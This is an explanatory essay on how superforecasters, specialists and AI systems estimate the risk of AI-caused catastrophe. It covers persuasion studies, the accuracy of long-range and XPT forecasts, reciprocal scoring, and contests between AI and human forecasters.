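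Short pieces of journalism have produced changes of about the same size. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes its study of 500 American and Dutch adults. After one article or video, their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory, which works to raise awareness of these risks, ran a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, and the average rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the media item. Some items with large increases in the mean had among the smallest changes in the median, so a few people who became much more worried may have pulled up the average. Neither study had a control group.

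An audience that hears both sides may become less worried. In June 2023, two supporters and two opponents debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards the opponents. This is weak evidence, because the audience voted yes or no instead of giving probabilities, and the organisers reportedly collected the second vote by email after the voting system failed.

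### Experiments with a comparison group

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of being asked twice by giving some people something irrelevant to read instead. Few studies of AI risk include this comparison and also measure the outcome as a probability. AI Impacts did both in an informal poll of the American public.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, both before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. Initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The ten real arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 percentage points. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged.

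The eleventh argument, a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, so how compelling they found an argument seems to have had little to do with whether it changed their estimates.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, increases became more common than decreases. Whether people raise or lower their estimates therefore seems to depend on what material the organisers include, although the numbers are small and AI Impacts did not check the data carefully.

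The argument from expert opinion, which was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, did worst. One reader suggested that people had moved towards the 5%, which would have meant lowering their estimate for the median person, who had started at 11%. If so, the same expert survey could raise the estimate of someone who had started at 0.1% and lower that of someone who had started at 20%.

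Alexander's experiment was much larger, but it measured concern on a scale from 1 to 10. He assigned readers to essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and a fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. The AI risk essays raised concern by about half a point on average, a statistically significant difference from the placebo. Readers who knew only a little about the subject beforehand moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than the rest.

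*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about existential risk from AI, with a short text under each, while a control group read none. In two experiments, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

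These two studies show that reading about AI risk can cause concern, so selection isn't the whole explanation. But we can't reliably convert a half-point increase in concern into a change in probability. Someone could become more concerned because extinction now seems worse or more vivid, without thinking it more likely.

Field also ran an experiment in which AI experts read either a short passage about technological risks or a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The passages had no statistically significant effect. However, only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each of the four texts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

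### How long the changes last

An estimate someone gives soon after reading an essay may not last. Alexander surveyed his readers again after a month and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained. But only 2,347 of the original 3,627 respondents took the second survey, so he could not tell whether the essays had a lasting effect on the rest.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a less favourable result for political issues. After British adults discussed these issues with a chatbot, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained a month later. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models, which suggests that discussion could move people further than an essay would. These results may not hold for AI risk or for professional forecasters.

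Vael Gates, a researcher, presented arguments about AI risk to 97 AI researchers in long interviews. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked whether they had changed their mind about anything said yes, but the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed theirs. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports that 51% of those followed up five to six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, this follow-up question asked for a yes or no answer, so a researcher who had become less worried could also say yes.

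### A trial that could settle more of the question

A better test would randomly assign superforecasters to two groups. One would spend perhaps 40 hours over two months studying the strongest arguments on both sides of AI risk, and the other would spend the same time on an unrelated subject, such as monetary policy. Everyone would estimate the risk before the trial, at the end and six months later, using the same definition and target date each time.

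The second group shows how much estimates change because of news and answering the question again. Suppose its median rises from 1% to 1.2% over the two months, while the median of the group that studied AI rises from 1% to 1.8%. Studying would then have raised estimates by a factor of about 1.5 (1.8 divided by 1.2), and the rest of the increase would have some other cause. If the first group's median fell relative to the second's, studying would have lowered estimates. The spread of answers would also help test the convergence claim, because studying should bring the first group's estimates closer together than the second's if the claim is right. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had no such comparison group.

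The choice of material would need care, given what happened when AI Impacts added counterarguments. Advocates of each side should choose their own best arguments and write replies to their opponents'. The organisers could then randomise which side each participant reads last, and should ask everyone for the later estimates, including people who stop reading.

If the arguments didn't change superforecasters' estimates, that wouldn't show that specialists had been worried from the start. The arguments might persuade most people but not those who do well in tournaments. Organisers could test this by running the same trial with machine-learning students who have not yet chosen a specialty. Field's survey suggests that plenty of people in AI are unfamiliar with the arguments. If the students became much more worried and the superforecasters did not, who becomes a superforecaster would explain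 the gap better than who becomes a specialist.

The main practical obstacle is that there are too few superforecasters. LEAP has enough for about 30 people in each group. Suppose that people's estimates typically drift up or down by a factor of three during the trial for reasons unrelated to study. With groups of 30, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if study changed estimates by a factor of at least 2.2. In LEAP, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2.1 times the superforecasters', so the trial could miss an effect large enough to close the whole gap. To have the same chance of detecting an effect that closed half the gap, measured as a ratio, the organisers would need about 140 superforecasters in each group, which in total is roughly three times as many as took part in the 2022 tournament.

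## Forecasts that have resolved, and what they show about long-range skill

Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within weeks or months, which leaves open how well they or anyone else can forecast decades ahead.

Long-range forecasting skill is hard to measure from old predictions. Open Philanthropy points out that many of them are too imprecise to assess, and that the information needed to check others may be secret, hard to find or untrustworthy. The useful evidence comes mostly from forecasts that researchers collected with scoring in mind, and there are few of those.

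### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked small groups to forecast changes in world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He could not score the last answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the specialists in these groups with highly educated generalists. The generalists were not superforecasters, a title that dates from the 2010s.

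Participants judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back up the claim with a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, because nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years ahead. He also left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the task too easy.

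The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them nuclear specialists. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists on borders and secession. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero, so its score is the share of events that happened.

| Subject and range | No-change rule | Generalists | Specialists |
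|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better mainly because they distinguished more sharply between likely and unlikely countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea all later declared themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, specialists gave these cases an average probability of 72% and all the others 9%, while generalists gave 52% and 13%.

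Specialist knowledge didn't help forecasters predict border changes. Specialists gave an average probability of 37% to changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up.

Whether engineers can build a very capable AI system seems closer to the nuclear questions, but whether governments and companies would keep it under control seems closer to the border questions. Superforecasters and specialists disagree mostly about control, so the nuclear specialists' success is only a weak reason to prefer specialists' forecasts of AI catastrophe.

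Tetlock and colleagues did not find that specialists exaggerated the dangers they study to make their work look important, though they had expected some exaggeration. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of four percentage points, and the generalists by six. The border specialists and the generalists both underestimated change.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave lower figures than the others for the first ten years (5% against 13%) and the first 25 (11% against 18%). Nobody used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups almost agreed about the chance over 50 years (29% and 30%) and over 100 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate so far would not change a reader's long-range estimate.

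The specialists may also have been lucky. If the true risk was 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear attack was 28% (0.95^25), so the outcome is consistent with a risk far higher than they estimated. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different score for catastrophes. The logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters more reason to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If the catastrophe never happens, it barely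 separates the two forecasters, because both score close to zero.

The study was small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to enter zero for any chance closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and the specialists' 3% would both have been entered as zero.

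Results over 25 years don't show how accurate anyone is over 80 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, the border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts still beat that rule after 100. Each curve is based on results for only three time ranges, so these projections are little more than guesses.

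### The first XPT questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. They were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in total, compared with the usual count of 59, probably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

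The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median does better than 84% of participants. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the third percentile.

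Both superforecasters and specialists therefore forecast better than most people, but individually they did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The short period may have helped the rules too. In Tetlock's older study, people did no better than the no-change rule on nuclear weapons after five years, but clearly beat it after ten and 25 years. XPT participants might likewise beat the rules on questions with later deadlines. However, a rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction until extinction happened, so comparing forecasters with it is a poor test of their judgement about catastrophes.

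The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because people's errors partly cancel. If the true figure is 100 and three people say 60, 90 and 150, their average error is 33, but the median, 90, is off by only 10.

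This is a good reason to trust a panel's median more than one member's estimate. But errors cancel only if they go in different directions. If the three had said 40, 60 and 70, their median would have missed by 40, four times as much as when the errors were scattered. If a panel's members share a mistaken assumption about AI, their median will reflect that mistake.

### AI moved faster than expected and climate technology slower

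The groups scored similarly overall, but their scores differed widely on some subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row covers an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

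| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Rapid improvement in large language models lay behind all four outcomes, so someone who failed to foresee it would probably have missed all four. The evidence is therefore closer to one or two surprises than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would make these results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that treats the outcomes as independent. Allowing for their shared cause, the evidence favours the specialists by a factor nearer to three or ten than to 65.

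Some of the superforecasters' error was visible early. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that in the first stage of the tournament they gave a 95% chance that the best score on MATH in 2024 would be no more than 55%. In July 2022 the model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts as the tournament went on, but still expected slower progress than the AI specialists did.

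Steinhardt notes that the specialists may have done better on MATH because they had heard about Minerva in time. A participant who commented on his post knew GPT-4's result on MMLU many months before the public did, and says he did not forecast that question for this reason. Hearing the news first is a real advantage, but it would help very little with a forecast for 2100.

On climate technology, the specialists were further off.

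| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The actual cost of hydrogen was 1.7 times what superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what specialists expected. On carbon capture, superforecasters were off by a factor of 32 and specialists by a factor of 60.

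Specialists in both fields expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The specialists may have understood AI unusually well, or people who work on a technology may just tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to meet their expectations. Six outcomes in two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

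### Accuracy and concern within the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants should have given lower estimates if the superforecasters' low estimates came from their skill, or higher estimates if the specialists' worry came from a better understanding of the world.

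This is evidence against a strong relationship between skill and low estimates, but a moderate one could have escaped notice. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between people's scores comes from luck, which weakens any correlation with those scores. In general, the correlation researchers can expect to see is the real one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If that share is a quarter and the real correlation is 0.3, they can expect to see 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15.

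With the tournament's 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The institute would therefore have had only about an even chance of detecting the link in this example, and a smaller chance if it could not score everyone. More resolved questions would make the comparison more informative by reducing the role of luck.

The quarter of XPT participants who were most accurate on short-range questions did not hold a distinctive view of existential risk. For now, deferring to them would not settle whether the estimate should be high or low. This is a problem for the conjecture that the superforecasters' record of accuracy is the reason to prefer their estimate.

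### Later forecasts about AI

Forecasters in another survey were much more worried about AI than superforecasters are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports results for 421 people, recruited mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

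| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
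| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the starting figures were out of date by the time people answered. Even so, this group predicted benchmark results fairly well and did not consistently overestimate them. It was much less accurate about AI's effects on the world, underestimating revenue by nearly half and expecting about three times as much public concern as there was.

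Among the survey's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores well therefore doesn't seem to require a particular view of when the most powerful systems will arrive.

A study of biological risk produced a clearer error. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert forecast of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

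Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The two medians imply that participants thought early success unlikely. Someone who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with such an AI system must give the system at most a 20% chance of early success (0.3 divided by 1.5), and less if they think some risk would remain without it, as everyone presumably did. A group's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's answers should be, but this result agrees with the dates that participants gave.

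More recent forecasts also look doubtful. LEAP's Wave 8 survey, in April and May 2026, asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

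On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, within the range that experts and superforecasters had forecast for December. A further rise of about 10% would have passed the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. Respondents in the last three days could have seen the new result, so the medians might have been lower if everyone had answered in April.

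On at least one measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. In the same survey, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. LEAP's superforecasters may not all have taken part in the XPT, but as a group they no longer seem to hold the outlook that led to such low probabilities for the benchmarks of 2022.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

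Forecasters usually say that faster progress would make AI more dangerous. In the biological study, the median expert's estimate was five times as high if AI could match the virologists. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster who gives such answers and then learns that progress is faster than she thought should raise her overall estimate to stay consistent.

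The size of the increase depends on how much the forecaster learned. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance and put the risk at 4% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is then 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%. If a run of surprising results makes her 60% confident of rapid progress, her overall estimate rises to 2.6%, even if she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

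Superforecasters may also have underestimated AI progress because they tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. This works well when the future resembles the past, but AI was improving at an unusual rate. If they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe the same way, they could have made the same mistake, since such a catastrophe has no precedent. They would also never get the feedback on extinction that corrected them on benchmarks.

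But we should be cautious about this argument, because expecting less change than the specialists did worked better on the climate questions. Forecasters can also be wrong about how quickly AI learns mathematics and still be right about whether it will kill people. A high score on MATH is weak evidence about whether an AI system could overcome the practical obstacles to killing everyone, which the superforecasters in the XPT doubted, or about whether people would resist and regulate AI, which they expected.

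Faster AI progress should have only a limited effect on the superforecasters' view of extinction risk. Their answers to the XPT follow-up survey imply that even if they became certain AGI would arrive by 2070, they would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 1%, half the specialists' estimate without that assumption.

Since then, superforecasters have raised their forecasts of AI's importance without becoming much more worried about the century as a whole. They may be stubborn, or they may never have based their low risk estimates mainly on expecting slow AI progress.

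Safeguards might also improve along with the technology. In the biological study, experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check customers and orders. So a forecaster who missed the progress but correctly expected a strong response could still be nearly right about the risk. But if the response came late, which is more likely when progress is faster, her forecast would be badly wrong.

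The missed benchmarks are therefore a good reason to raise superforecasters' near-term estimates, where timing matters most, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates for 2100. Moving from 0.38% to 3% requires a different view of what happens after powerful AI arrives, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

### How many outcomes would separate 0.38% from 3%

Even learning that AI hadn't caused human extinction by 2100 would do little to show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% was the better estimate. It would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.027, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right.

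Extinction would be evidence in the specialists' favour by a factor of 7.9 (3% divided by 0.38%), but almost nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the result will slightly favour the superforecasters, even if the true risk was 3% or higher.

Scoring could show which of the two estimates was better if there were many independent questions of this kind, each with a true probability of either 0.38% or 3%. Each event that didn't happen would multiply the odds in favour of 0.38% by 1.027, and each one that did would multiply the odds in favour of 3% by 7.9. The logarithms of these factors add, so we can use them to calculate the average gain per question.

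If 3% is right, the average gain for 3% is:

0.03 × ln(7.89) − 0.97 × ln(1.027) = 0.0620 − 0.0259 = 0.0361

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), which is about 3.00. Dividing this by 0.0361 gives about 83 questions. If 0.38% is right, the average gain for 0.38% is smaller:

0.9962 × ln(1.027) − 0.0038 × ln(7.89) = 0.0266 − 0.0079 = 0.0187

It would then take about 160 questions. The lower estimate is harder to confirm because almost all the evidence for it comes from events not happening, and each non-event adds very little.

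These numbers are averages, and a single series of questions could turn out quite differently. If 3% is right and a judge scores 83 questions, there is still an 8% chance that none of the events happens, and the evidence would then favour the wrong estimate by about 9 to 1.

The same method shows how hard it would be to settle some of the other disagreements between the groups.

| Estimates | Factor in favour of the lower if nothing happens | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
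|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, XPT: 0.38% and 3% | 1.027 | 83 | 160 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, LEAP: 2.4% and 5% | 1.027 | 271 | 343 |
| AI extinction by 2030, XPT: 0.0001% and 0.02% | 1.0002 | About 3,500 | About 15,500 |

The estimates in the last row differ by a factor of 200, but the outcome in 2030 will provide almost no evidence about which is more accurate, because both groups are nearly certain that humanity will survive until then.

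Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because a question has only one outcome however many people answer it. Researchers could instead ask about rare events in other fields, such as coups in stable countries or failures of large dams, and collect hundreds of results within a few years. This would show who can tell a 0.4% chance from a 3% chance when there are past cases to learn from. Readers would still have to assume that the skill carries over to an event with no past cases. It may not, since Tetlock's border questions suggest that expertise can fail to help on one subject even when it helps on a related one.

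More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and some should be more informative because the groups disagreed about events that could plausibly happen. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09. Another question asks about international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. Both groups expected about two, so the result will test their accuracy but can't show which group to prefer.

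## Using panels as benchmarks when the outcome cannot be checked

Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting human extinction, so researchers have looked for something they can score sooner. One option is to score them on how well they predict another skilled panel's answers. This gives forecasters a reason to study the question, but it makes their estimates more accurate only if the other panel is close to the truth.

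### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock described this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. A year later Karger and colleagues adapted it to existential risk. It works like this:

1. Organisers choose people with excellent forecasting records and assign them at random to two teams.
2. The teams study the same question separately.
3. Each team predicts the median answer of the other team.
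4. The organisers compare each prediction with the other team's actual median, and the closest predictions earn the best scores.

Suppose the question is how likely an engineered pandemic is within 25 years, and the second team's median is 3%. A member of the first team who predicted 3% gets a perfect score, and one who predicted 10% scores badly. Both find out within days, so they can learn from the result and try again.

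Reciprocal scoring could lead people to guess at opinions instead of thinking about pandemics. Karger and colleagues trace the idea to a contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which entrants win by choosing the faces that most other entrants will choose. An entrant has no reason to choose the face she likes best. Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid this problem by asking forecasters to predict the answers of people known for accuracy. If you expect careful people to study the evidence and reach a sensible answer, the best way to predict their answer is to study the evidence yourself.

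This is a game-theoretic equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. But there are others. For example, if forecasters all expected each other to repeat the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they could all answer 5% and score perfectly without doing any work. Karger and colleagues say organisers need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, and they also count on forecasters caring about their reputations and about reducing the risks.

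Even with good rules, honesty pays only under a further condition. Suppose a forecaster reports q, the other team's median turns out to be M, and the penalty is the squared gap between them. Her expected penalty is:

(q − average expected M)² + the variance of M

She can't affect the variance, so she does best by reporting the median she expects on average. That equals her own probability only if she expects the other team to agree with her on average.

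She may have good reason to expect disagreement. Suppose she has noticed a flaw in a standard safety argument and puts a risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the other team will notice it too and say 10%, and a 75% chance that they will miss it and say 2%. Her best report is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, so the method gives her a reason to understate a risk that she may understand better than anyone else.

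### What the validation shows, and how a shared bias escapes it

Researchers can test the method on questions whose answers they later learn. According to Karger and colleagues, the 2021 work showed that accuracy in predicting other forecasters' answers is highly correlated with accuracy in predicting events, at least in the short run. The reciprocal score is therefore a reasonable way to identify good forecasters before the outcome is known.

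The correlation is less certain for forecasts decades ahead. On ordinary questions, skilled people usually end up near the truth, so predicting their answer is almost the same task as predicting the event. If skilled people are badly wrong about something that has never happened, someone could predict their answer correctly and still be wrong about the event.

Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 4%, but everyone the organisers recruit assumes that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time, and so estimates about 0.4%. Each team predicts the other's estimate almost perfectly and gets an excellent score, even though both estimates are about ten times too low. Assigning people to teams at random doesn't help, because it makes the teams alike in their mistakes as well as in their skill.

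Organisers could instead have superforecasters predict the specialists' estimates, and specialists predict the superforecasters'. The two groups are less likely to share a mistake, but a superforecaster who thinks the specialists are alarmist would score best by reporting a high figure that she doesn't believe.

Karger and colleagues accept that these scores are only a "silver standard". They would trust the scores only if they prove useful, for example by reducing random variation in estimates or by predicting things that can be checked. They also propose "shadowing", which pairs each long-range question about the world with a question about what the other team will forecast. Forecasters get quick feedback on the second question, and researchers can eventually compare its answer with the answer to the first.

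### Why good predictors of opinion gave lower estimates

The XPT used this kind of scoring for its long-range questions. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts consistently gave lower estimates of existential risk. The 16 superforecasters who did this best fit that pattern: their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%.

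Even if people who predict opinions well also predict events well, the correlations don't show that their lower risk estimates are more accurate. Suppose skill at predicting opinions has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy about events and −0.3 with risk estimates. The correlation between accuracy about events and risk estimates could then be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.68. The direct comparison, on the XPT questions that have resolved, found no significant correlation between accuracy and risk estimates.

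People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and this could produce the result even if everyone were equally skilled. The table shows two imaginary participants, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and 10%. Each guesses a group's median by taking the geometric mean of their own estimate and the actual median.

| Own estimate | Guess for superforecasters (actual 0.38%) | Wrong by a factor of | Guess for specialists (actual 3%) | Wrong by a factor of |
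|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 5.1 | 5.5% | 1.8 |

The sceptic predicts superforecasters better and the worried participant predicts specialists better, although both are equally good at setting aside their own opinions. Which of them scores higher overall depends on whose forecasts they are predicting and how the organisers combine the scores. This would also explain why XPT participants who were strongly concerned about AI risk overestimated how worried other people were.

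Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking each target group separately. If the participants with low estimates were better even at predicting the specialists, they probably did understand other people's views better. That would show that they knew about the disagreement and kept their low estimates anyway, but not that they were right about extinction.

### How good AI forecasters have become

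Superforecasters are scarce and expensive, so researchers have started asking AI systems for forecasts too. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model with extra software that guides it through a long process of finding and weighing evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Its estimate, which took five minutes and $8 of computing, was 7%. A second system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Reciprocal scoring rewards this sort of agreement, but all three forecasts could still be wrong.

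Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, and a team of its top human forecasters, called Pros. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' lead has almost vanished. In the table, a negative score means that the bots did worse, and zero would mean a tie.

| Contest | Bot team's score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
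| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition that ended in September, an AI system took first place for the first time and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that round at 15%.

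The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and it warned that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare superforecasters with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

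Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually work in teams and revise often. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

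Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench beat the market prices. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the limit applies to the human result as much as to the AI one. Human extinction has no comparable price to copy, because nobody can profit from betting on extinction if no bets pay out afterward.

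The Metaculus contests are better evidence because people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. They suggest that by late 2026 the best AI systems were about as good as the best people on ordinary short-range questions.

### What AI forecasters say about AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Several leading AI models make new forecasts for it every week (project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median forecast. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

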